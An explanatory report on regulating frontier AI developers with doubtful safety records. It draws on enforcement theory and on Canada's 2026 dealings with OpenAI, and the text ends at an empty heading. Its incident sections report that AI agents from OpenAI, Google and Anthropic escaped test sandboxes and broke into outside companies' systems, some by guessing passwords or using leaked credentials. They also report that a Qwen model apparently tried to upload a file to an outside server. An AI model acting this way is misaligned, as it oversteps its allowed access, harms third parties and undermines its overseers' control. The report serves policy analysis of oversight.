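# How regulators should oversee AI developers with doubtful safety records

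## What makes a developer's safety record doubtful, and what can a regulator do about it?

A small number of companies, known in the field as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A regulator is any public authority that oversees these companies, such as a ministry, a privacy commissioner, a state attorney general or the European Union's AI Office.

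Regulators in older industries can often test products themselves. The US road-safety agency, for example, crashes cars into walls and publishes the results, as the Associated Press points out in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. AI companies mostly run their own tests, so a regulator has to judge them largely by their record. That record becomes doubtful when incidents, broken promises, late disclosures or disputed claims give reason to distrust how the company handles safety, even if it broke no law.

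### From training to release

Developers first train a neural network to predict enormous quantities of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Many of these tasks now require the model to act as an agent, running programs and using networks with little human direction. The developer or a contractor also tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. These tests usually run in a sandbox, a computing environment the model should not be able to leave, and testers may remove some of the model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do.

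Staff may then use the model before anyone outside the company sees it. Before release, the company compares its test results with its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. It describes the tests and safeguards in a document called a system card. The company can later cut off access if it keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to it, but anyone can copy the weights, the numbers that make up the model, once the company publishes them.

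A regulator could step in at any of these points, but it cannot see most of them. Anyone can try a model once it is on sale, but outsiders can't observe a training run unless the company lets them, and a regulator may first hear of a problem from the company's own incident report. This matters because the best-known failures of 2026 happened during testing, before release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK had insufficient controls on training and internal use, no requirement for safety evidence before release, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. With these gaps, a regulator learns of a danger at about the same time as the public.

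In October, US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and evaluation, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They include limiting what each AI agent can reach, planning for shutdowns, and restarting a run only when senior leaders accept the risk.

### Five kinds of evidence

The clearest reason to doubt a developer's safety record is an incident that caused harm or nearly did. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an incident proves that particular safeguards failed, but not that the developer was negligent, and it is weak evidence that the developer is worse than its rivals. Incident counts need the same caution. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites 80 incidents at OpenAI, but *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'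 Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) points out that these are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed attacks. Others can also share the fault. *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed breakouts linked to tests by a single contractor, Irregular.

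Google's part in that affair is the example of late disclosure. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* gives the chronology. In May, during a test by Irregular, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with login details it found in public repositories. Irregular told Google in late July. The public found out in mid-September, after the Wall Street Journal had sent Google questions. The length of the delay depends on the starting date, since this was about four months after the event but only about seven weeks after Google knew. Google says that it informed the three companies and federal authorities, and that the matter did not warrant public disclosure because the model did no damage and stopped once it recognised a real target. If that account is right, Google hid nothing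 from the government, but it still applied its own standard of what the public needs to know and went public only when a newspaper asked.

Broken promises are harder to establish than they look, because a regulator can compare a firm's conduct with its promises, but the firm can also change the promises. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that Anthropic downgraded its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, in February under competitive pressure. "Downgraded" is a journalist's judgment, and "under competitive pressure" is a claim about motive. A weaker policy does prove that the firm can revise its commitments when they become burdensome, so a regulator should place less value on the next one. To find out whether the firm also became less careful, someone would have to check whether it then did anything that the old policy ruled out.

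An outside test can contradict what a firm has told people, and a good one is hard to dispute because others can repeat it, but good tests are rare. Cohere, a Canadian developer, said in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, as The Vanguard USA reported in *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Cohere competes with Alibaba, so a regulator would want a neutral party to rerun the test before relying on it. Even a confirmed result would contradict Alibaba only if the company had given an assurance that its model doesn't do this. AI firms have also disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers discovered them, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Such a discovery proves that the firm's public account was incomplete,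 but not whether the firm knew about the incident.

Staff see things that no outsider can. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two firms of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI, as CityNews reported in *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). His warning shows that an insider was alarmed enough to speak publicly, but much of it is a judgement about the future, which a regulator cannot verify. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, has complained that people who put a percentage on human extinction are presenting a gut feeling as a measurement. He has a commercial interest in the debate, but his point is fair. It applies much less to a warning that names a skipped test or an ignored alarm, because an investigator can check those. Silence from staff does not prove that a developer is safe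 either. Former employees told MPs that contractual restrictions and financial disincentives discourage people from speaking, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

### The firm holds the evidence

Nearly all of this evidence starts inside the company, and an episode at Anthropic shows how severe this information asymmetry can get. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that Anthropic told its Claude models in test instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and three Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations, with the earliest intrusion in April. Anthropic discovered this in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its own transcripts. The two affected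 organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The victims did not know, no regulator could have known, and the company did not know for three months, even though it had the transcripts all along. The regulator lacks the logs to reconstruct what happened, the model to rerun the test, and the specialists to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

The power to demand documents solves only part of this. Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. In his complaint, he says the company's answers to his office's subpoenas amounted to "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replies that it has dealt constructively with his office and will continue to. No court has yet ruled on which account is right. Even when a firm cooperates fully, a regulator has to know which records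 exist before it can ask for them.

A firm can also give outsiders access voluntarily, and OpenAI has begun to. Inc. Russia (2026) describes a pilot in which outside research groups, including METR and Apollo Research, get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. This is far more access than outsiders usually get, but OpenAI still decides its limits. Apollo may examine only the models and training periods agreed beforehand, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

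### Safety institutes and regulators

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to build the missing expertise. These public bodies test models and advise ministers, but they are not regulators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

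The weakness of that position showed in September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, though AISI said that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister announced that testing of the latest models was under way. No British law had changed, so access still depended on the goodwill of the companies and of a foreign government.

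The American counterpart is even weaker. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. The Associated Press found that in early November the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

A regulator, by contrast, can compel developers to cooperate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of safety incidents, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the FTC does not specialise in AI models. In both countries, then, the specialists and the legal powers are in different bodies. The Commons committee wants Britain to create a new statutory regulator with enforcement powers and keep AISI separate as its source of technical evidence. Meanwhile,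 the government has tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

### Two ways to get it wrong

With so little evidence, a regulator will sometimes misjudge a firm. It may trust a careless firm and leave people exposed to its next incident. Or it may punish a careful firm that looked harder for problems and disclosed what it found, which teaches other firms to search less and write vaguer reports.

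The second mistake is easy to make because the public record counts only incidents that a firm both detected and disclosed. Suppose one firm has 100 incidents, detects 80 and reports all 80, while another has 300, detects 60 and reports 20. The record shows 80 incidents for the first firm and 20 for the second, so a regulator that goes by the count will penalize the better firm.

OpenAI makes roughly this argument in its own defence. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson told the Associated Press the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified, after the company had published detailed technical and independent reports. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that the full extent of the problem remains unknown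 because the company isn't transparent. Both could be partly right, since a firm can publish more than its rivals and still leave out the most important information.

Regulators should also limit the credit they give for disclosure. If publishing an incident gave a firm immunity, a careless firm could publish every incident without fixing anything. A more lenient regulator will more often excuse careless firms, and a harsher one will more often punish careful firms that disclose their incidents. Only better information reduces both mistakes, which is a reason to ask who found each incident, how soon the firm told the people affected, and what it changed afterwards.

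### The available responses

From mildest to harshest, a public authority can respond in these ways:

- A conversation, in which officials put their worries to the firm and nothing binds either side.
- A voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law obliges the firm to make or, in most cases, to keep.
- An undertaking, a promise that the firm gives a regulator to settle or avoid a case, and that may carry legal consequences if the firm breaks it.
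- A reporting duty, a legal obligation to tell an authority about certain events, such as incidents or near misses.
- An audit, in which people whom the firm does not control examine its safety claims and see evidence that is not public.
- A binding order, a legal command to do something or to stop doing it.
- A fine, a sum of money that the firm must pay for breaking the law.
- Withdrawal from the market, a ban on offering the model at all.

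Most of what governments did in the autumn of 2026 belongs near the top of this list. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in late November and pressed them about the pace of progress, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Six companies signed a one-page White House Accord in September, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary throughout, so even the audits are only promises. In October, Britain was still only considering a duty to report incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the duty might apply only to operators of essential services, who are the victims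 of such incidents, and not to AI companies.

This ranking by severity is only rough. California is asking a court for an order that would change how OpenAI tests its models, for the profits from the alleged misconduct, and for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court found one violation in each of the 80 incidents, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 in total penalties. The court might count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, but at $400,000 the penalties would trouble the company much less than the order. Withdrawal, the most severe measure, works only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Once a company has published the weights, a ban can stop it from offering the model but can't remove the copies others already have.

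## Why might a regulator cooperate with a firm it distrusts?

Economists usually start from deterrence. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, described law enforcement as a set of public choices. The public decides how much to spend on police and courts, which helps determine how likely an offender is to face conviction, and it decides how heavy the punishment will be. A firm that cares only about money compares the result with what it stands to gain, and complies when

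chance of punishment × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a law requires a developer to finish certain safety tests before releasing a model (the figures here are invented). Finishing them would delay the release by a month and cost $60 million in lost sales, while the fine for skipping them is $200 million. The regulator would discover the breach 40 percent of the time and could prove it in court in half of those cases. The chance of punishment is therefore 20 percent and the expected penalty is $40 million, so the developer skips the tests. To deter it, the regulator must raise the chance of punishment above 30 percent or the fine above $300 million. Statutes often cap fines, as the EU AI Act does, so better detection may be the only option. If a month's lead over a rival were worth $250 million, a $200 million fine would not deter the developer even if detection were certain.

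### What cooperation can buy

A regulator can deter a firm without trusting it, which makes deterrence attractive when the firm has a doubtful record. But deterrence requires a rule clear enough to enforce. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, notes that cooperation matters most where nobody can write such a rule in advance. In AI, for example, legislators can order a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, but they can't list the tests that next year's model will need.

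Scholz investigated two pollution cases in California. In one district, a manufacturer and the local agency agreed on changes to the production process that cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, at considerably lower cost. In another district, a firm fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest scrubber it legally could and ran it at minimal efficiency. Scholz put rough numbers on both outcomes and on two hypothetical ones, in which the firm deceives a trusting agency or the agency accepts the firm's improvements and then demands the scrubber as well.

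| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million; emissions fall 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; emissions fall 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; emissions fall 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; emissions fall 75 tons |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the two sides meet only once, the firm evades and the agency enforces strictly. The firm then spends $3 million to cut 75 tons, when it could have cut 100 tons for $2 million.

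Regulators and firms meet again and again, however. Scholz's solution is tit for tat: the agency is flexible at first, enforces strictly in the round after the firm evades, and becomes flexible again once the firm complies. Whether this works depends on how much the firm cares about the next round. Call the firm's payoffs *t* (it evades a flexible agency), *r* (both cooperate), *p* (it evades a strict agency) and *s* (it complies with a strict agency). Then Scholz's condition is that the weight on the next round must exceed the larger of

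(*t* − *r*) / (*r* − *s*) and (*p* − *s*) / (*t* − *p*).

The left-hand ratio determines whether a firm in good standing is tempted to cheat, and the right-hand ratio determines whether a firm already under strict enforcement will accept one bad round to win back flexible treatment. With the costs in the table, both ratios equal 0.5. Scholz estimated that an average industrial company put a weight of about 0.8 on the following year, so most firms should cooperate.

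Scholz assumes that the firm wants only to minimise its costs, so the argument holds even if the firm is dishonest. A regulator can therefore offer flexible treatment to a firm it distrusts, provided the regulator can detect cheating and leave the firm worse off for it.

### How much detection does cooperation need?

In Scholz's basic model, the agency always learns what the firm did by the end of the round. An AI regulator usually won't, so this section uses a simpler game with imperfect detection. In each round, the developer earns 5 for evading or 3 for complying if the regulator cooperates, and 1 for evading or 0 for complying if the regulator punishes. The regulator detects evasion with probability *q*, and once it does, it punishes the developer forever. The developer weights the next round by δ, the round after that by δ², and so on.

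By evading once, the developer gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3). If the regulator detects it, the developer loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3), and that stream of losses is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Cooperation therefore holds when

*q* × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or *q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

To deter evasion, the regulator has to detect at least 25 percent of evasions when δ = 0.8, and at least 67 percent when the developer is less patient, at δ = 0.6. Below δ = 0.5, even perfect detection doesn't deter evasion, because the developer cares too little about the future for any later loss to outweigh the immediate gain.

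The threat also has to be credible. If the developer thinks the regulator will act on only half of the evasions it detects, then at δ = 0.8 the regulator must detect 50 percent of evasions rather than 25. The required rate also rises to 50 percent if punishment is milder, so that a punished developer earns 2 per round rather than 1. If punishment doesn't lower the developer's payoff at all, no detection rate will make it cooperate.

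Scholz explains that a firm punished for ever has no reason to improve, because it stays on the blacklist whatever it does. But if the regulator forgives the developer after a single round of compliance under punishment, the developer loses only 3, once. The regulator then has to detect about 83 percent of evasions at δ = 0.8, and at δ = 0.6 even certain detection is not enough. A regulator that sees little of what happens inside a firm should therefore require several rounds of verified good conduct before forgiving it.

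### The pyramid of responses

Ian Ayres, a law professor, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, reached much the same policy from a different view of human motives. Their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) draws on Braithwaite's years of interviewing executives and watching inspections in nursing homes, drug companies and coal mines. He found people who cared only about profit, but also many who obeyed costly rules when they faced practically no legal risk. At two nursing homes with otherwise poor standards, the owners kept caring for residents who had run out of money, at a substantial loss.

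Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that a regulator can go wrong by relying on persuasion or punishment alone. Profit-seekers will exploit a regulator that only persuades. If the regulator mostly punishes, it insults managers who were trying to do the right thing, and they put their energy into resisting it. The regulator can't reliably tell these people apart beforehand, and the same manager may behave differently on different days, so it should try persuasion first and get tougher if that fails.

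Responsive regulation arranges the available measures as a pyramid. Most of the work happens at the base, where officials talk to the firm and advise it. If the firm doesn't respond, they issue a warning, then seek civil penalties, then criminal ones, and finally suspend or revoke its licence. When the firm starts to comply, they move back down the pyramid. Regulators need the power to suspend or revoke a licence because fines deter only firms that weigh the consequences, so an irrational or reckless firm may have to be stopped directly. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* (2019) describes responsive regulation as arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement of recent years.

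Steps between a warning letter and a ban make a regulator's threats believable. Without them, a firm that filed an incident report two weeks late could ignore the letter, because it would know that no reasonable official would ban a popular model over a late report. But a regulator might actually impose a modest fine, so having more steps available lets officials resolve more problems by talking to firms.

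For AI, the pyramid lacks its top sanction, since in most countries a frontier developer holds no licence that a regulator could revoke. A regulator would need some equivalent, such as a court order to stop a training run or the power to keep a model off the market. Without one, it would have no severe sanction to back up its talks with developers at the base of the pyramid.

*Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* also hypothesizes that escalation is likely to produce the intended reaction only if the regulator can align the law and the moral views of the people it regulates. Engineers who think a testing duty is sensible may take a fine as a fair reminder, while those who think it pointless may learn only to do the paperwork.

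### Lighter penalties for firms that report themselves

A cooperative regulator can also improve its chance of learning about a breach by reducing the fine for firms that report themselves. If the developer that skipped its safety tests stays silent, it faces a 20 percent chance of a $200 million fine, an expected cost of $40 million. If the fine for self-reporting is $39 million, the developer does slightly better by confessing. The regulator then hears about the breach for certain rather than 40 percent of the time. Deterrence hardly changes, because a firm considering a breach still expects to pay about $40 million.

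*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two advantages of self-reporting schemes. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect those who report themselves, and they face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one. Malik had explored the theory of self-reporting a year earlier.

The discount must not erase the penalty, though, or firms could break the rule, report it and keep the gain. Leniency also cannot replace detection. With a 2 percent chance of punishment, a developer that stays silent would pay only $4 million on average, so the regulator would have to cut the fine below $4 million to get a confession. A fine that small would persuade hardly any developer to delay a release.

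AI developers present two further difficulties. First, they can report only what they notice, and Anthropic missed its models' intrusions for three months. If a firm faces even a reduced fine for incidents it reports but none for those it never notices, it has a reason not to look. The regulator therefore needs to require firms to monitor their models and keep logs, with a separate penalty for failing to do so. Second, an authority can promise leniency only on its own behalf. California's case against OpenAI draws on incidents that the company itself reported, and firms that have seen this may hesitate to report incidents to any authority. Reducing fines for firms that report will work much better if the law limits how other authorities can use the report, or at least makes them take the disclosure into account when they set a penalty.

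### Evidence from pollution control

The best evidence on these theories comes from environmental regulation, and it gives neither side everything it wants.

*Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (Government Executive, 2008) summarises an early study by Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School and Jodi Short of Georgetown University, which examined a self-policing programme at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). On average, facilities that promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. When Toffel and Short split the sample, they found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records, but no such evidence among those with more problematic records.

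In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to study when facilities that had promised to regulate themselves actually did so. Facilities followed through more often when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions, and when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those with poor compliance histories were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement based on deterrence.

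The repeated game predicts the result on surveillance. The result on threats fits Ayres and Braithwaite's view that regulators should keep sanctions in the background for as long as they can, although it looks like a problem for deterrence. A firm that signs a pledge to avoid prosecution gets what it wanted when it signs, so it has less reason to keep the pledge afterwards. Selection may also explain part of the gap, since regulators are more likely to threaten firms they already suspect.

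The finding on poor compliers poses the biggest problem for cooperating with a distrusted firm. In the game, past behaviour is irrelevant as long as the firm cares enough about the future. Real firms with bad records may be short-sighted or too badly organised to do what they promise. A manager who can't get the alarms repaired won't respond to incentives as Scholz's formula implies. In either case, a regulator can't treat the firm's promise as a substitute for inspection.

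Fines can deter firms other than the one fined. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine for a water pollution violation reduced the violation rate among plants in the same state by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as the effect on the fined plant. They attribute this to the regulator's reputation, because managers elsewhere learned that the agency was serious and adjusted. By this account, studies that look only at the offender greatly underestimate the effect of a fine. Shimshack and Ward therefore expected a relatively small extra investment in enforcement to produce a surprisingly large improvement in water quality.

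The two-thirds cut was from a low starting rate, since roughly 98 percent of the plants already complied with the main discharge limits in an average month. A cut of that size would reduce a 2 percent violation rate to about 0.7 percent. Enforcement was also easier because the regulator could compare a measured discharge with a numerical limit. No comparable number exists for whether a developer took adequate care with an AI agent. But in both settings, an official who goes easy on one firm also teaches its rivals what to expect.

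In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite lists later studies that he says provide evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence, though he is not a neutral judge of his own theory. Rechtschaffen (2000) prefers to keep deterrence as the foundation of environmental enforcement and add more help with compliance, more flexibility and mandatory disclosure. The two camps want many of the same tools but differ over where to begin. Short and Toffel's results support Rechtschaffen's approach when the firm has a bad record and Braithwaite's when it has a good one.

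### Does the argument hold for AI developers?

There are too few frontier AI developers for a study like Short and Toffel's, so the case for cooperating with them rests on reasoning from these theoretical models and from other industries.

Scholz argues that cooperation is easier when inspectors see the same firms often. He cites 1,515 inspection sites per inspector at the US workplace-safety agency, which had a reputation for strictness, and 63 at California's more cooperative milk and dairy division. Because there are few large AI developers, a regulator could assign a whole team to each. But a few large firms can also resist together. Scholz shows that firms can defeat an overbearing agency if they all evade at once, because the agency then has to spread its resources thinly. He expects such pacts to suffer from free riding, but five companies can coordinate more easily than five thousand.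 The regulator's best response is to give firms a reason to leave the pact, by offering faster reviews or lighter paperwork to those that open their records and keeping strict enforcement for those that don't.

Fast releases are a more serious problem. Scholz treats slow detection as a longer round. If a firm gives next year a weight of 0.8 and the agency needs two years to discover the firm's conduct, the effective weight falls to 0.64. In the game with imperfect detection, that raises the detection rate needed for cooperation from 25 percent to 56 percent. With a three-year delay the rate would be 95 percent, and with a four-year delay cooperation would be impossible. A developer in a race may work on a scale of months, and it may have sold and retired a model before an investigator finishes. A developer that expects the next model to decide the race has even less reason to care about the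 regulator's goodwill afterwards.

Litigation is even slower than cooperation, and a cooperating firm can hand over logs the same week. But this speed helps only if the firm keeps handing them over when they are embarrassing. The regulator can shorten the time between checks by tying each one to an event the developer can't postpone for long, such as the start of a large training run or the release of a model, and by requiring incident reports within days.

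Deterrence and tit for tat both rely on penalising a firm after it has done something wrong, which is a problem if the harm is irreversible. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that Becker thought there was an optimal amount of crime, because both crime and fighting it are costly to society. That is reasonable for offences that a society can absorb and compensate for, but it makes no sense for an accident that kills very large numbers of people, or for the release of dangerous model weights that nobody can recall. There may be no next round in which to punish the firm, and it may not have enough money to pay for the damage.

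Because of this objection, a regulator should not rely on cooperation alone, but it can still cooperate on most matters. It can discuss testing methods with a developer, accept unconventional safeguards and forgive late paperwork, while insisting on proof of safety before any irreversible step. For those steps, it should start near the top of the enforcement pyramid, even though this will sometimes delay a safe model.

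A regulator may cooperate with a firm it distrusts because it depends on that firm for information. In Scholz's table, strict enforcement against an evasive firm improves the agency's own result from 50 tons to 75, so the firm has good reason to expect retaliation. But if an AI developer can respond to punishment by withdrawing access to its unreleased models, the regulator may learn less after punishing the firm than it did while the firm was deceiving it. The threat of retaliation stops working once the firm knows that retaliating would hurt the regulator. Britain's AI Security Institute, which can't demand models, is in roughly this position.

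Regulators usually defend cooperation on the grounds that some access is better than none. That is certainly true for research, and an institute that only tests and advises may be right to keep on good terms with everyone. But a regulator that has to enforce the law can't stay on good terms with a firm in exchange for access. It needs the law to require access, so that a firm under investigation owes at least as much information as a firm in good standing. Until the law does, the regulator can depend less on the developer by getting evidence from sources the developer does not control, including hosting companies, victims and former staff.

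Cooperation also creates a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. This can happen without bribery. Officials who talk to the same managers every week, and learn the technology mostly from them, may start to see every problem as the firm does. Bergquist's *Controlling the Regulators* describes how North Carolina's environmental agency settled a case against the power company Duke Energy for a small fine and did not make it remove coal ash from leaking ponds. After a later accident, many people blamed the agency for yielding to industry. But Bergquist also reports that budget cuts had reduced the agency's staff by two-thirds between 2011 and 2014. It is hard to tell from outside whether a regulator is captured or underfunded, because either problem can lead it to settle for small fines.

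To prevent capture, Ayres and Braithwaite propose including public-interest groups in the regulator's dealings with the firm, so that a third party knows what the two agreed. This is harder in AI, where the evidence may include security flaws and trade secrets that a developer would have good grounds for refusing to show a campaign group. Vetted outside specialists could take part instead, as long as the regulator rather than the developer chooses them and decides what they see. The regulator can also write down in advance which events will trigger a harsher measure, and publish its reasons whenever it decides not to use one. This gives up some of the flexibility that made cooperation attractive, but the regulator should accept that loss when it already distrusts the firm.

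## What did Canada obtain from OpenAI by agreement?

Canada obtained two sets of promises from OpenAI in 2026, and neither came with a fine. The federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, got the first by summoning the company to Ottawa after a mass shooting. The country's privacy commissioners got the second at the end of a three-year investigation into ChatGPT. OpenAI gave the commissioners deadlines and agreed to report its progress to them. Its promises to the minister had no public deadlines, and nine months later it was still hard to tell which of them the company had kept.

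### The shooting and the letter

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Five of the victims were students at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Solomon that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. They saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for telling the police, so OpenAI did not report the account to anyone.

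The Wall Street Journal reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had wanted to alert the police (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). After the Journal broke the story, Solomon summoned the company's safety team (Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). He and three other ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. The Logic reported that Solomon found OpenAI's protocols lacking. O'Leary's letter followed two days after the meeting.

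On 4 March, Solomon spoke by video with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the minister, Altman repeated two of the letter's promises and made three new ones. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) lists the new ones. The table sets out all seven promises. The police force in the table is the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

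| Promise | Source | Outside check | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with the government and experts to strengthen the criteria for referring users to police | Letter | None named | Solomon's office says OpenAI has strengthened how it assesses threats |
| Set up a direct contact with Canadian police | Letter and call | None named, though the RCMP would know | Solomon's office says OpenAI is in contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre |
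| Direct users in distress to local help | Letter and call | None named | Unclear |
| Get better at detecting banned users who return, and review detection thresholds periodically | Letter | None named | OpenAI says it has improved detection |
| Review previously flagged cases under the new criteria and report any missed ones to the RCMP | Call | None named, though the RCMP would receive the referrals | Solomon's office says OpenAI has reviewed past cases |
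| Assess how to involve Canadian privacy, mental-health and police experts in high-risk cases | Call | None named | Unclear |
| Provide a report on new systems for identifying high-risk offenders and repeat violators | Call | Canadian AI Safety Institute | No public sign of the report |

OpenAI put the first four promises in writing. The evidence for the other three is mainly Solomon's account of the call. A company spokesperson told BetaKit about some of the steps but did not specifically confirm the review of old cases (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting and pressure*).

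Most of the promises are hard to check because OpenAI didn't say what its efforts should achieve. It could "strengthen" its detection by changing a single setting. It promised only to consider involving Canadian experts. The review of old cases would be easy to check if OpenAI said how many cases it had reviewed and how many it had referred, and the RCMP confirmed the number of referrals. In September, Solomon's office said that OpenAI had carried out a review, but the statement as reported in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* gave neither figure.

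It is also unclear how much OpenAI changed because of Canada's pressure. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria, which would be before the shooting. The criteria no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary said that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. Nobody outside the company can check whether this is true without seeing both the criteria and the account.

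### The safety institute's review

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute offered the best chance of an outside check on OpenAI. It is a federal body that funds research, runs joint tests with other countries and gives guidance to developers and the public. Solomon asked it to examine OpenAI's systems and advise his office, but it had to negotiate for access because it is not a regulator.

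On 10 April, Solomon said that the institute now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). On 30 April, he said the process wasn't finished. Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* reported that the institute was still working out "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", and that the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms. OpenAI may have agreed to full access in principle and then bargained over what that meant. Even so, Solomon had told the public that the institute had access to all the protocols almost three weeks before he admitted that it was still negotiating.

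In the meantime, Solomon used the review as a reason to delay new rules. He said the government had to "first see what's in there before we can regulate" and that "hard cases make bad laws", an old legal saying that means a rule written after one shocking case often fits other cases badly. The warning is reasonable here, since a rule strict enough to catch this shooter might also send police to many people who were writing crime novels or venting anger. Solomon also said the government didn't understand how OpenAI set its threshold for reporting users. Marc Miller, the culture minister, argued that the failure was "fundamentally a human error", because the software had flagged the account and people had decided not to report it.

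But waiting for information makes sense only if the information arrives. On 10 June, less than six weeks after Solomon's remarks, the government introduced Bill C-34, which covers AI chatbots. In late September, his office still described the institute's review as ongoing. The government had either learned enough from an unfinished review or gone ahead without it. Either way, it could have set a date in April after which it would act with or without OpenAI's documents, which would have given the company a reason to settle the terms of access quickly.

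The institute does not seem to have published a report on OpenAI. In July its website had a new blog post on what information AI evaluators should share, but no report on the company. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that Solomon announced $2 million for the institute's cybersecurity research on 3 December. By then there was still no public sign of the institute's findings or of the report that Altman had promised. Either document may have reached the minister privately. If so, he knows more about OpenAI's safeguards than the public does, but nobody else can judge whether his confidence or doubts are justified.

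### What the ministers had not seen

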